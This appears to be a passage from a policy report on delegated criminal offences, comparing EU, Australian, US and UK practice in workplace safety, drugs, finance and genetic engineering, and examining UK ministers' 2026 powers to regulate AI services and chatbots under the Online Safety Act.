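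### Essential elements in EU law

European Union legislation raises a similar issue, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, fills in the details of many EU laws. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may let the Commission supplement or amend only the law's "non-essential elements". The law must state the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block a measure that the Commission adopts under this power, and can be given the right to revoke the power.

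The treaty does not define "essential". The EU's Court of Justice gave some guidance in 2012, when it annulled rules for patrols at the EU's sea borders. The Council had made these rules under a power to add detail to the Schengen Borders Code. The rules let border guards stop ships, search them and detain people on board. The court held that measures like these required political choices and interfered with fundamental rights, so the EU's legislature had to decide on them itself.

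Penalties are not always essential. In 1992 the court let the Commission exclude farmers from a subsidy scheme for a year for making false claims, because the exclusion only supported a policy the legislature had already chosen. The court expressly did not rule on criminal penalties. Its 2012 reasoning suggests that the decision to punish people would count as essential, because a prison sentence interferes with liberty far more than a lost subsidy does.

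The EU does not usually create crimes directly. It passes directives that tell member states which conduct to criminalise, and national parliaments write the offences. But the Commission can still affect their content. The 2024 directive on environmental crime covers, among other things, the use of chemicals restricted under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, where this is likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial environmental damage. The Commission can add chemicals to the REACH list. If it did, dangerous use of a newly listed chemical could become a crime in every member state that had based its offence on the list. A trivial breach of the list would not become one of these crimes, because the legislature set the harm requirement in the directive. The EU AI Act also lets the Commission adjust some of its definitions, but the Act is enforced mainly through administrative fines.

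### Australia's drafting guide

Australia has a written constitution, but its High Court places almost no limit on delegation. In *Dignan* (1931), it upheld regulations on hiring dock workers that carried criminal penalties, although the statute behind them gave the government very little guidance. Restraint comes instead from the Attorney-General's Department, whose *Guide to Framing Commonwealth Offences* (2011) tells federal officials how to design offences. Senate committees use the guide when they examine bills and regulations.

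The guide says that an Act should leave the content of an offence to another instrument only where there is a demonstrated need. This need may arise, for example, because the content is too detailed or technical for an Act, the subject keeps changing, or the offence has to follow a treaty. A test for dangerous capabilities in AI models could meet most of these conditions, so the guide would probably allow regulations to specify it. It would be harder to justify using regulations to determine whether releasing a dangerous model is a crime at all.

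The guide is much firmer on penalties. Regulations should not create offences punishable by prison, and fines should normally stop at 50 "penalty units" for a person and 250 for a company (A$16,500 and A$82,500 at the 2025 value of A$330 a unit). Even a strict liability offence in an Act should normally carry no prison term and a fine of no more than 60 units for a person or 300 for a company. Under these rules, British ministers could not use instruments to create imprisonable offences.

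A fine of A$82,500 would not deter a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run. To deter frontier developers, an Australian government would have to put the offence and a much larger penalty in an Act, and use regulations only for the details. The penalty ceilings therefore push serious offences towards parliament without requiring a definition of "serious".

Australia's parliament also has a stronger veto than Britain's. If a member of either house gives timely notice of a motion to disallow a regulation, and the house has not dealt with the motion within 15 sitting days, the regulation automatically ceases to have effect. An Australian government therefore cannot save a regulation by never scheduling the debate, as a British government can.

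### Finding the rule

In *Panama Refining*, the other American case of 1935, the government had been enforcing a limit on oil production that an amendment had accidentally deleted. The companies, the prosecutors and the lower courts had all failed to notice. Congress created the Federal Register that year, and agencies must now publish their rules in it. The government generally cannot use an unpublished rule against someone who did not actually know about it.

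American agencies also have less freedom to borrow from outside documents. A federal regulation can adopt a technical standard, but only the edition it names, and later editions have no effect until the agency adopts them. Australia has a similar default, although an Act can override it. The automatic updates in British shipping law would therefore need special authority from parliament in Australia, and an American agency could not copy them by regulation. These limits mean that the law may lag behind the standard for years.

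In 2009, the EU's Court of Justice held that a list of items banned from hand luggage could not bind passengers because the Commission had not published the annex containing it. Security staff at Vienna airport had made a passenger, Gottfried Heinrich, leave his plane because he was carrying tennis rackets. The same objection would apply to a secret AI safety test, even if the regulator had good security reasons for withholding it.

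| | What the enabling law must contain | Who sets the penalty | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | An intelligible principle. The Supreme Court has not decided whether crimes need more | Congress, in the statute | Federal Register. Outside standards apply only in the edition named |
| Germany | A clear indication of what kind of conduct is criminal | Parliament, in the Act | Official gazette, or the EU's Official Journal for EU rules |
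| European Union | All essential elements, and the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power | National parliaments, within any minimum set by a directive | Official Journal. Unpublished duties do not bind individuals |
| Australia (mostly guidance) | A good reason for leaving content to regulations | Parliament. For offences created by regulations, normally no prison and at most 50 penalty units, or 250 for companies | Federal Register of Legislation. Unregistered instruments are unenforceable |

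## How well have delegated offences worked in other hazardous industries?

Britain has used delegated offences for decades to regulate workplaces, the drug trade, finance and genetics laboratories. That experience shows fairly clearly how well each set of rules kept up with changes in its field, but it is much less clear how much harm the criminal law prevented.

### From factory rules to general duties

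Before 1974, British workplace safety law consisted mostly of detailed rules for particular machines and trades. A committee under Lord Robens, the head of the National Coal Board, reviewed the system and reported in 1972. *Why Robens?* (Ashton, 2022) reports that nearly 500 statutory instruments were then in force, and that new regulations under the main Acts took an average of five years to go from first draft to law, with one taking fifteen. In five out of six accidents reported under the Factories Act, nobody had broken a specific regulation.

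The committee took that last figure to mean that the regulations did not address most of what caused accidents, such as poor training and supervision, though it could also mean that they worked well against the hazards they covered. The committee wanted a short statement of employers' duties, backed by codes of practice more than by regulations, and accepted that this meant "some degree of recession from direct Parliamentary control".

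The resulting *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires employers to protect their workers, and anyone else their work might harm, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Ministers add regulations, mostly on the advice of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and under the negative procedure. HSE can also approve codes of practice with a minister's consent, without a vote in Parliament. Section 33 makes it a crime to break either the general duties or the regulations.

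Two prosecutions from 2025 illustrate both kinds of duty. According to Mondaq's *2025's Five Most Important UK Health & Safety Prosecutions*, Cambridgeshire County Council had to pay a £6 million fine for breaching a general duty after three people died on its guided busway, a concrete track for fast buses. British Airways had to pay more than £3 million under the Work at Height Regulations 2005 because two baggage handlers fell through gaps beside aircraft. Parliament had never debated a rule about guided buses or baggage platforms, but the general duty covered the busway and a minister's regulation covered the platforms.

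Even with delegated powers, the new system was slow to produce rules. In June 1974, weeks before the Act passed, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. *Unravelling the maze* (Myers, 2022) describes the three reports that an expert committee published on such sites between 1976 and 1984. The main regulations requiring the most dangerous sites to submit a safety report came only in 1984. General rules on hazardous substances took until 1988, partly because employers and unions were slow to agree. Ministers had the power to make rules throughout, but working out what the rules should require took years. During that time, the general duties were the only law that applied to many of the risks.

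Codes did not replace regulations either, although Robens had hoped they would. Myers, a former HSE official, recalls that the regulator issued codes to support regulations and came to prefer informal guidance, which was faster to write and amend.

### Who has to prove what

At trial, the 1974 Act is much harder on employers than most criminal law. If the prosecutor shows that a firm exposed people to a risk, section 40 requires the firm to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The firm only has to prove this on the balance of probabilities, but if it can't, it will be convicted even if the court is unsure whether more was reasonably practicable.

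Approved codes add to the pressure. Suppose HSE had approved the code that calls for weekly checks of the seals on a brenzol tank. Once the prosecutor proves that the firm skipped them, section 17 requires the court to find that the firm failed in its duty, unless the firm satisfies the court that it complied some other way. The firm with electronic sensors could still win, but it would have to show that the sensors were good enough. An approved code can therefore shift the burden of proof on a disputed point in a criminal trial, even though Parliament never voted on the code.

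The Court of Appeal upheld section 40's reversed burden of proof in *R v Davies* (2002). It reasoned that employers choose to go into business, that they know best what precautions were open to them, and that the offence carried only a fine. In 2008 Parliament added prison sentences of up to two years for most offences under the Act but left the burden unchanged. Because the court relied partly on the absence of a prison sentence, its ruling may offer less support for copying section 40 into a new offence that carries one.

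### Stopping the work

The Robens committee doubted that prosecution did much to fix dangerous workplaces, and it preferred notices. In a passage quoted in a submission to the Queensland Parliament (2018), it concluded that the long process from investigation to fine was "not a very effective way" of getting a quick remedy.

Under section 22, an inspector who believes an activity risks serious personal injury can prohibit it by notice, whether or not it breaks any rule. Ignoring the notice is an offence. Under the old law, inspectors needed a court order, and Myers says courts made only a handful a year. HSE now issues thousands of notices, and few firms appeal. An improvement notice gives a firm time to correct a breach, and an appeal automatically suspends it. A prohibition notice stays in force during an appeal unless a tribunal suspends it.

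The regulator can also use notices to deal with an activity that nobody has written a rule for. In July 2026 HSE announced its first prohibition notice against an occupational health provider, a company that tests workers for early signs of conditions such as asthma and hearing loss. Its staff were untrained and unsupervised, so the tests could have missed these conditions.

HSE seems to enforce the law far more often through notices than through trials. *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025) lists about 1,200 notices prohibiting work, 3,200 improvement notices and 246 completed prosecutions. The courts convicted in 96% of the prosecutions and imposed more than £33 million in fines. The next year there were 250 prosecutions and £34.5 million in fines, but the conviction rate fell to 88%, according to Gordons LLP's *HSE provides enforcement insight in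 its Annual General Meeting* (2026).

Prosecution used to be more common. *Health and Safety Executive*, a minister's written answer published by the UK Parliament, records 2,956 offences prosecuted in 1975 and 2,035 in 2001/02. These figures can't be compared directly with today's because they count separate offences, and one case may include several. Convictions also fell steeply more recently, from 672 in 2015/16 to 361 in 2018/19, according to the British Safety Council's *HSE flags fall in convictions for safety breaches as concern* (2019). HSE thought that defence lawyers were contesting more cases and that many inspectors were new to the job.

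### Did the 1974 Act save lives?

The rate of fatal injuries at work fell by 88% between 1974 and 2019/20. Accidents killed 495 workers in 1981 and 126 in 2025/26, and HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) puts the current rate at 0.37 deaths per 100,000 workers. There are three problems with crediting the Act for the whole decline.

Deaths were falling long before the Act. The death rate among factory workers fell by about three-quarters between the 1900s and the 1960s, according to figures in Sirrs (2015), a history of the Robens reforms. Spence (2022), in *What difference did Robens make?*, found that the fatal injury rate fell by 3.5% a year in the 1960s and 4.8% a year after 1974. That is an improvement, though the two series cover different groups of workers.

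Several other countries did about as well without the Act. Over broadly similar periods, the rate fell by 4.2% to 4.7% a year in Canada, France, Japan, Poland and Spain. It fell by 7.2% a year in Germany from 1990, but by only 1.1% a year in the United States from 1992.

Workers in Britain also moved from mines and factories to offices. *Trends and context to rates of workplace injury*, a study by the University of Warwick for HSE, found that injury rates fell largely because people changed occupations. Spence reads the study as showing that this explains about 60% of the fall in reported non-fatal injuries between 1986 and 2003.

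Spence still concluded that the Act deserved some credit, especially for non-fatal injuries. The rate of these injuries rose by 1.2% a year in the 1960s but fell by 4% a year from the mid-1980s, and it fell faster than in most of the comparable countries. This seems a fair reading, but Spence had been HSE's chief statistician, and independent evidence is scarce. Ragnar Löfstedt, who reviewed health and safety law for the government in 2011, found little robust peer-reviewed work on the questions he was examining, according to Brightmine's *Review of Löfstedt report on health and safety regulation*.

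Even if the Act worked, nobody can say how much of the effect came from its offences. As prosecutions fell after 2015, the death rate kept falling, though more slowly than before. Perhaps the notices mattered more, or the much larger fines that courts began to impose in 2016 made up for the smaller number of cases. Death rates also differ widely between industries subject to the same offences. In farming, forestry and fishing, where many people are self-employed and work alone, the death rate over the past five years was 21 times the average for all industries.

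Delegated offences have the weakest record on harms that are slow to appear. HSE estimates that past exposure at work, mainly to chemicals and dust, still causes around 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer. A regulator can count a fall from a ladder the same week, but the harm from breathing asbestos may take decades to appear, and a new rule is then too late for the people already exposed.

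### Controlled drugs and the chemists who outran the list

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 makes it a crime to produce, supply or possess any drug on a list of "controlled drugs". The maximum sentence depends on whether the drug is in Class A, B or C. Ministers can change the list by an order that amends the Act itself, but they must first consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a body of experts, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the order.

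Ministers who must consult experts can still reject their advice, and a power to amend a list can let them change penalties. UK ministers moved cannabis from Class B to Class C in 2004, then moved it back in 2009 against the advice of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. The maximum sentence for possessing it fell from five years to two, then returned to five, though neither the drug nor the wording of the offence had changed.

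A list of chemical names gives excellent notice of what is banned, because a laboratory can test whether a powder contains a listed substance, but it is easy to evade. Mephedrone, a stimulant that shops sold as "plant food", spread across Britain in 2009 while it was legal. Ministers banned it in April 2010, together with a family of related compounds. Sellers switched to naphyrone, which fell just outside that family, and ministers banned it in July. By 2014 the EU's drugs agency was receiving reports of about two new substances a week.

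Ministers can define a whole family of drugs by its chemical structure, which is called a generic definition. This can work well. A 1977 order covered a group of compounds that included MDMA, or ecstasy, years before the drug became popular in British clubs. But a definition wide enough to cover future drugs may also cover other substances. In 2016 ministers widened the definition of synthetic cannabinoids so much that it covered compounds used in medical research, and they had to narrow it in 2019.

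Since 2011 ministers have also been able to ban a drug for up to a year while the council studies it, a power much like the one the US Supreme Court upheld in *Touby*. Supplying a drug under a temporary ban is a crime, but possessing it for personal use is not. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty because the risk of a mistaken ban falls more on sellers than on their customers.

Parliament eventually stopped trying to keep up with new drugs and passed the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which bans the supply of any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The Act exempts alcohol, caffeine, nicotine, medicines, food and drugs already controlled under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. Ministers can add exemptions by regulation, but can remove only those they added. So Parliament defined the offence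 broadly and gave ministers a power they would mostly use to narrow it. The prosecutor must prove, among other things, that the supplier knew or ought to have suspected that the substance was psychoactive.

Under the broad definition, disputes over which substances the law should cover moved from the list to the courts. The advisory council had warned in 2015 that it would be hard to prove that a substance was psychoactive without evidence from people who had taken it. In 2017 some trials of people selling nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed because it is also a medicine. The Court of Appeal ruled against the sellers on that point within months. Another defendant then argued that the gas did not act directly on the nervous system, and lost in 2018. In 2023 ministers put nitrous oxide on the old list, again against the council's advice.

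The Home Office reviewed the 2016 Act after two years and found that shops had largely stopped selling the drugs openly and that fewer people were using them. The share of 16- to 24-year-olds in England and Wales who had taken one in the past year fell from 2.6% to 1.2% in the first year. But street dealers took over much of the trade, and the review found little sign that use had fallen among homeless people and others who used the drugs most heavily. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the Act's effects from those of other changes, such as the drugs going out of fashion. Still, the Act plausibly worked best on sellers who had a shop and a reputation to lose.

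### Finance and a boundary that moved late

Financial law separates the crime from the rules more clearly than workplace or drug law does. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 sets a maximum of two years in prison for carrying on a regulated activity without permission, and allows a defence of due diligence. The Treasury lists the regulated activities in the Regulated Activities Order 2001, and both Houses of Parliament normally have to approve additions.

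Firms inside the boundary must follow the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the industry's main conduct regulator. The FCA writes thousands of pages of these rules without a vote in Parliament, but breaking one is generally not a crime. The FCA can instead impose large fines or withdraw a firm's permission. In 2024 it fined Starling Bank almost £29 million for weak controls against financial crime, under a rule that requires little more than reasonable care in running the business.

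Separating the criminal offence from the regulator's rules makes both easier to justify. People must be able to find out what a criminal offence covers, and the Order defines this, though it is long and full of exceptions. The regulator's rules can be vaguer and can change every few months because nobody can be imprisoned for misreading them. However, some breaches of the separate money-laundering regulations are criminal, and NatWest had to pay £265 million after pleading guilty to offences under them in 2021.

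The boundary has been slower to change. The Order exempted interest-free credit that the borrower repaid within a year in no more than twelve instalments, so a dentist or a sports club could let people pay in stages without a licence. Companies such as Klarna then used the exemption to offer "buy now, pay later" loans to millions of online shoppers. These lenders did not have to check whether borrowers could afford the loans, and borrowers could not take disputes to the financial ombudsman.

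In February 2021, a review for the FCA led by its former interim chief executive, Christopher Woolard, called for urgent regulation of buy-now-pay-later lending, which had almost quadrupled in 2020 to £2.7 billion. The Treasury could do this by statutory instrument, without a new Act. It consulted in 2021, published a draft in 2023, consulted again in 2024 after a change of government, and made the order in July 2025. Regulation was to start a year later, more than five years after the review.

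Some of the delay was justified, because simply deleting the exemption would have made it an offence for dentists to offer credit without permission. The Treasury eventually regulated the specialist lenders and left out shops that offer their own credit. But a power to act fast doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The FCA could complain about the gap, and it regularly reports on such gaps, but it could not change which firms needed its permission. That power would have let it decide who could be imprisoned for operating without permission.

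### Experiments with genetically modified organisms

The rules on genetically modified organisms are the closest parallel to training an AI model because they apply to an experiment before anyone has carried it out, whereas workplace, drug and financial rules mostly apply to things that people already make or sell. In the mid-1970s scientists had just learned to move genes between species and, as with AI now, nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. From 1978, regulations under the 1974 Act required British laboratories to notify the authorities of such work.

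The current version, the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, requires a laboratory to assess the risk before starting work. For micro-organisms, the laboratory considers the organism it is altering, the gene it is adding and what the combination might do, and takes advice from a safety committee. It then puts the work in one of four classes, each with its own minimum precautions, such as sealed cabinets, filtered air or waste treatment.

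| Class | Risk | When the work may begin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | When the regulator acknowledges the laboratory's first notification. Later class 1 projects need no notice |
| 2 | Low | 45 days after the regulator acknowledges the notification, or on acknowledgement if the site is already cleared for class 2 or higher |
| 3 | Moderate | After written consent |
| 4 | High | After written consent |

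If a laboratory cannot tell which of two classes is right, it must use the stricter precautions unless it satisfies the regulator that it doesn't need them. It must also review the assessment if the work changes or new evidence casts doubt on it. Because ministers made the regulations partly under the 1974 Act, starting class 3 work without consent is an offence under section 33, even if nothing escapes and nobody is hurt.

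The scheme depends heavily on the laboratory's own judgement, since the scientists who want to do the experiment make the first decision about its class. This is tolerable because the regulator can check their reasoning against what is already known. Class 1 is easy to justify for altering a harmless strain of *E. coli* that laboratories have used for decades, while the known danger of a lethal virus gives both scientists and the regulator a starting point for classifying work on it.

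No modified organism from a British laboratory is publicly known to have caused an outbreak. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the rules worked, because most of this research turned out to be much less dangerous than scientists had feared and could have had a good record under almost any rules. The authorities relaxed the early controls as they learned that the danger was lower.

Work with ordinary pathogens is a harder test of containment, and the results are less reassuring. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died after catching smallpox in a University of Birmingham building that housed a smallpox laboratory. The authorities prosecuted the university under the 1974 Act but could not prove how the virus had reached her, and the court acquitted the university. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in Surrey, probably through old and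 leaking drains, and infected cattle nearby. The department that licensed and inspected work with the virus there was also a major customer of the laboratory. A review later that year recommended moving licensing and inspection to HSE.

### What the better results depended on

The rules worked best where an inspector could measure what they restricted. A chemist can identify mephedrone, and an inspector can measure the gap beside an aircraft. When Parliament instead defined substances by their effect on the mind, lawyers began to argue about how to prove that effect. The amount of computing used to train an AI model is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly, but they are new, and a model can pass a test and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to check.

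Experience mattered as much, because Robens's committee could learn from a century of factory law and about 1,000 workplace deaths a year. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and a few years of history, so regulators have no accident rate they could use to tell whether a new rule had helped. If the worst accidents are rare and very large, waiting for enough of them to produce good statistics would be far too harmful.

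The success of delegated offences also depended on a regulator with enough staff and enough independence from the industry. HSE had almost 3,000 staff in 2024/25, though not all of them inspect workplaces, and HSE (2026) reports 14,927 proactive inspections in the following year. Regulators have often gained independence only after a disaster. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government moved responsibility for offshore safety to HSE from the energy department, which also promoted the oil industry. No country has an AI inspectorate with a comparable record, and many of the people who could staff one work for the developers.

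Genetic engineering is the only case in which the authorities made rules before they had experience of the hazard. They began with strict precautions, required laboratories to report their work, and loosened the controls as evidence came in. They were also lucky that the organisms were mostly harmless and the early mistakes did little damage. An AI regulator could take the same cautious approach, but it could not assume that the risks would turn out to be as small.

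## What power have UK ministers already taken over AI services?

Since April 2026, UK ministers have had the power to rewrite most of the Online Safety Act 2023 for services that use AI, although the UK has no inspectorate for frontier AI. They could use this power to extend the Act's existing criminal offences to AI companies, and perhaps to create new ones. The government asked for it because it feared that chatbots would produce illegal material or help people commit crimes. The power therefore concerns what AI services do for their users more than how developers train models.

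### What section 216A allows

The Online Safety Act regulates search engines and "user-to-user" services, where people share content with each other. It already covers some chatbots because they search the live internet or let users share generated content. Others are not covered because they answer only from their underlying model and have no sharing feature, according to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), which explained the new power to Parliament.

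Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts a new section 216A into the Online Safety Act, which lets ministers close this gap. The Secretary of State may by regulations "amend any provision" of the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences". The Act's list of these offences includes terrorism and fraud.

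An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of what it does. The definition covers both ChatGPT and a furniture shop's website with a chatbot for delivery questions. Officials told Baroness Kidron, a peer who campaigns on children's safety online, that they had drafted the scope as widely as possible and meant to narrow it in the regulations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The section lets ministers exempt particular kinds of service, and they will probably exempt services like the furniture shop's website.

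Regulations under section 216A can, for example, require AI companies to assess the risk of illegal content and act on it, to report child sexual abuse material, and to pay fees to Ofcom. Ministers can also use them to amend or repeal provisions of the Act, including its definitions. The only provision expressly excluded is section 234, which defines "harm".

The regulations can also let the Secretary of State make further regulations setting "threshold conditions" for AI services, like the user numbers that Wikimedia challenged in court. The first set of regulations must go through the affirmative procedure, but England and Fox point out that nothing guarantees the second set as much scrutiny.

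Regulations may cover services based abroad, but only those with links to the UK. According to the memorandum, people in the UK must be able to use the service, and there must be reasonable grounds to think that its illegal AI-generated content poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

### How existing offences could reach AI firms

Breaching most duties in the Online Safety Act can lead to a civil fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the Act's chapters on information and enforcement create criminal offences, and section 216A lets ministers extend both chapters, among others, to AI services.

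The information offences apply when Ofcom sends a company a notice asking for information. The company commits an offence if it fails to comply or knowingly or recklessly sends false information. Ofcom can also make the company name a senior manager, who can be personally guilty of an offence for failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent such a breach. Under the enforcement chapter, a company commits an offence if it ignores, without a reasonable excuse, certain Ofcom decisions on child sexual abuse material or the protection of children. Several of these offences carry up to two years in prison.

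All of this normally depends on whether the company provides a service that the Act regulates. If a minister adds AI services to the definition of "regulated service", a chatbot company that then sends Ofcom test results it knows to be false could be prosecuted, even though the minister's regulations do not mention a crime. This works like adding brenzol to a list of dangerous chemicals. It is a fairly mild use of the power, because Parliament debated these offences in 2023 and set the penalties itself.

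Redefining "illegal content" would be more contentious. Content is illegal under the Act if it amounts to an offence, and many offences require intent, which is difficult to apply to text that no person wrote. Lord Clement-Jones, speaking for the Liberal Democrats, wanted a promise that the regulations would remove any need to prove human intent for AI-generated content. A minister could remove that requirement by changing the definition. Companies might then have to block answers that a person could write without committing an offence, provided they lacked the required intent.

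### Could ministers create new offences?

Jonathan Hall KC, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, read the clause the day after the government published it. He concluded in *Round 2* (2026) that it was wide enough "in principle" to let ministers create new offences. He wrote that, unless he had missed something, Parliament should amend the clause to rule this out.

The section Parliament enacted does not exclude new offences or limit the penalties that regulations could attach to them. England and Fox thought the power could even support offences aimed at users, such as possessing an AI tool designed to generate illegal content. The clause's long list of permitted uses does not prevent this, because saying that a power "includes" certain uses does not limit it to them.

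Still, a court might disagree with Hall, because judges read Henry VIII powers narrowly when their scope is in doubt. Another government amendment to the same bill would let ministers require people convicted of child cruelty to register their details with the police. According to the *Delegated powers memorandum*, that clause expressly allowed regulations to create offences for breaches, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. Section 216A has no such wording, and a defendant could argue that Parliament would have included it if it had meant to let ministers create new crimes punishable by prison.

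The prosecution would answer that "any provision" should be read literally, and that a new offence can reduce the risks the section describes. The outcome is hard to predict. A single line excluding new offences would have settled the matter, and the government would have given up little by including it if it only wanted to extend existing duties.

### The government's case and its critics

The government's main argument was that it wanted to act quickly once it had consulted and gathered evidence, "rather than waiting for another suitable bill". It also said that chatbots work differently from social media and search engines, so applying the old duties might not be enough. It did not yet know, it said, which new duties would be effective. The memorandum described the power as constrained and predictable, because ministers would impose duties like those already in the Act.

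The lack of evidence is an honest reason for taking the power, but under the government's own guidance, unfinished policy is a bad one. England and Fox thought the government should have finished consulting and then introduced a bill. They noted that a short bill on one subject can pass in weeks, or even days if necessary, so the government did not have to choose between making regulations in months and passing an Act in years.

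The clause also reached MPs late. The government published it on 2 March 2026, after the bill had been through all its normal stages in the Commons, and MPs could first consider it on 14 April. By then the Lords had made 532 amendments to the bill, according to the House of Commons Library (2026).

Hall did not think such powers were necessarily wrong, given how fast the technology changes. He worried more that Parliament would be poorly informed when the regulations arrived. He doubted that Ofcom would publish its own view of the pros and cons, so MPs might have to rely on briefings from the government and lobby groups. Lord Russell of Liverpool, drawing on his time on the Lords committee that examines secondary legislation, told peers that the quality of much of it was "lamentable" and that departments often failed to supply proper explanations or impact assessments, as Parallel Parliament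 records.

Lord Clement-Jones wanted something like the super-affirmative procedure for significant policy choices. That procedure requires a minister to publish a draft and consider Parliament's comments before asking for a vote. It would have partly addressed Hall's concern, because MPs could have pressed for changes before the text was final. The enacted section requires only the ordinary affirmative procedure.

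Speaking for the Conservatives, Lord Davies of Gower called the clause "the Henry VIII power to end all Henry VIII powers". He warned that a future government might use it to remove all regulation of AI. Regulations that did this seem unlikely to survive a legal challenge, since they must be for, or connected with, reducing the risks of harm that the section describes. A minister could exempt some services as part of a wider scheme, but would struggle to justify regulations that only deregulated.

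His broader point about future governments was stronger, because the Act gives the power to "the Secretary of State", which in law means whichever one holds the job. The science and technology department helped write the memorandum in March, but by the autumn it no longer existed, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The culture department is now responsible for online safety.

### Two offences drafted in Parliament

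The same Act contains an AI offence that did not need such a broad power. When the government introduced it in 2025, the offence covered making, adapting, possessing or supplying a program made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, and carried a maximum sentence of five years in prison. According to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a minister told the Lords in March 2026 that the final changes clarified the drafting and did not change the policy.

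Parliament could write this offence itself because the subject is unusually simple. The images are already illegal, and hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to own a tool built to make them. The offence also depends on what the tool is for, so nobody has to choose a threshold or decide how much risk is acceptable. It therefore does not normally cover a general-purpose model that can produce such images but was not made or adapted to do so. The Lords voted 145 to 121 against Kidron's proposal to add a duty to assess the risk of AI systems generating these images, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

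Kidron then proposed a set of offences for chatbots in general. One amendment would have made it a crime to create or supply a chatbot that produced content promoting terrorism, threatening national security or encouraging activity that threatened public safety. It would also have been a crime to supply a chatbot without assessing the risk of such content, or to identify a risk and take no steps to manage it before release. The maximum sentence would have been five years. Another amendment dealt with content harmful to children.

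The offence of releasing a chatbot with a known and unmanaged risk is perhaps the closest either House has come to a crime of unsafe deployment. But the drafting shows that putting an offence in an Act does not make it precise. The wording of the first offence included no fault element or defence, so on a literal reading a company could be guilty if its chatbot gave one dangerous answer among millions. Judges might have read in a requirement of fault, but companies would have had to wait for a prosecution to find out.

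Lord Davies asked who would go to prison: the engineer who built the chatbot, the employee who pressed "publish", the senior managers or the investors. He also wondered whether Apple would be liable for listing the app in its store. Kidron had offered to work with both sides of the House to improve her text over the following weeks, which was a good answer to the complaint that it was rough. She also argued that the government's alternative gave families nothing they could rely on, because ministers might never use the power.

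On 18 March 2026 the Lords passed the first of Kidron's chatbot offences by 203 votes to 148, as UK Parliament records, and later that day also approved the government's power by 83 to 64. The government opposed the offences and offered a progress report on its regulations instead. Kidron called this "process not action" and asked the Lords to insist on her amendments. On 16 April the Lords refused by 121 votes to 115, and the offences were dropped.

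Companies can still find outdated accounts of this. *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, advice published by the law firm RPC on 11 June 2026, described the amendments as still on their way to the Commons. The bill had become an Act six weeks earlier, and section 249, which requires the progress report, had replaced the chatbot offences.

### What ministers have done with the power

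Section 249 requires the Secretary of State to report to Parliament by 31 December 2026 on progress towards making the regulations, unless ministers put draft regulations before Parliament first. By early December, more than seven months after the Act passed, ministers did not appear to have published a report or draft regulations.

Ministers have been working on other parts of online safety. On 16 November, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) announced changes to four codes and a new code on detecting illegal content. These recommend, for example, that certain services use technology to find previously unidentified child abuse images. But the codes belong to the existing regime, so they do not apply to chatbots outside it.

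The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 sets a firmer timetable for a related power, which lets ministers restrict children's access to internet services, possibly including chatbots. Ministers had to report before 29 July 2026 and must make regulations within 12 months of the report, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. In September the Secretary of State, Lisa Nandy, told MPs she was on track to lay the first regulations, which would ban social media for children, by the end of the year (Mondaq's *Children's Online Safety* (2026)).

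The government introduced this second power even later than section 216A, when the two Houses were already exchanging final amendments. Hall wrote in *Another Software Update to Online Safety* (2026) that the government was "legislating at speed to allow itself to legislate at speed". Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* reports that Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, put the scale of the changes at about a third of the Act.

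The different deadlines probably matter. Section 249 requires a minister to explain what has happened, and the minister could comply by reporting that nothing has. As with buy-now-pay-later loans, ministers have no legal duty to use the power.

### When a senior manager commits the crime

Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* may matter more to AI companies than section 216A, though it doesn't mention AI. It came into force on 29 June 2026. It makes an organisation guilty of an offence if a senior manager commits that offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Parliament introduced this rule in 2023 for economic crimes such as fraud, and section 250 extends it to every offence in UK law.

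A "senior manager" can be more junior than the directors whose knowledge mattered under the old test. The term covers anyone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the organisation's activities or in deciding how it is run. If the head of storage at a large chemicals company knowingly keeps 600 kilograms of brenzol without a licence, the company is now probably guilty too, even if the board knew nothing. The section provides no defence for a company that took reasonable precautions.

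As a result, an AI offence that required proof of knowledge would be much easier to enforce against a large developer. Suppose it were a crime to release a model knowing that it had failed a required safety test. If the executive in charge of releases knew of the failure and approved the release anyway, both the executive and the company would be guilty.

If a junior tester knew that the model had failed but the executive did not, no senior manager would have committed the offence, so the company could not be convicted through section 250. This might give a developer a reason to keep its executives uninformed. Parliament could address that by making recklessness enough for the offence, or by requiring a named executive to read and sign the test results.

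Section 250 does not work in reverse to make managers guilty of whatever their company does. An Act needs separate provisions for that, such as those on named managers in the Online Safety Act.

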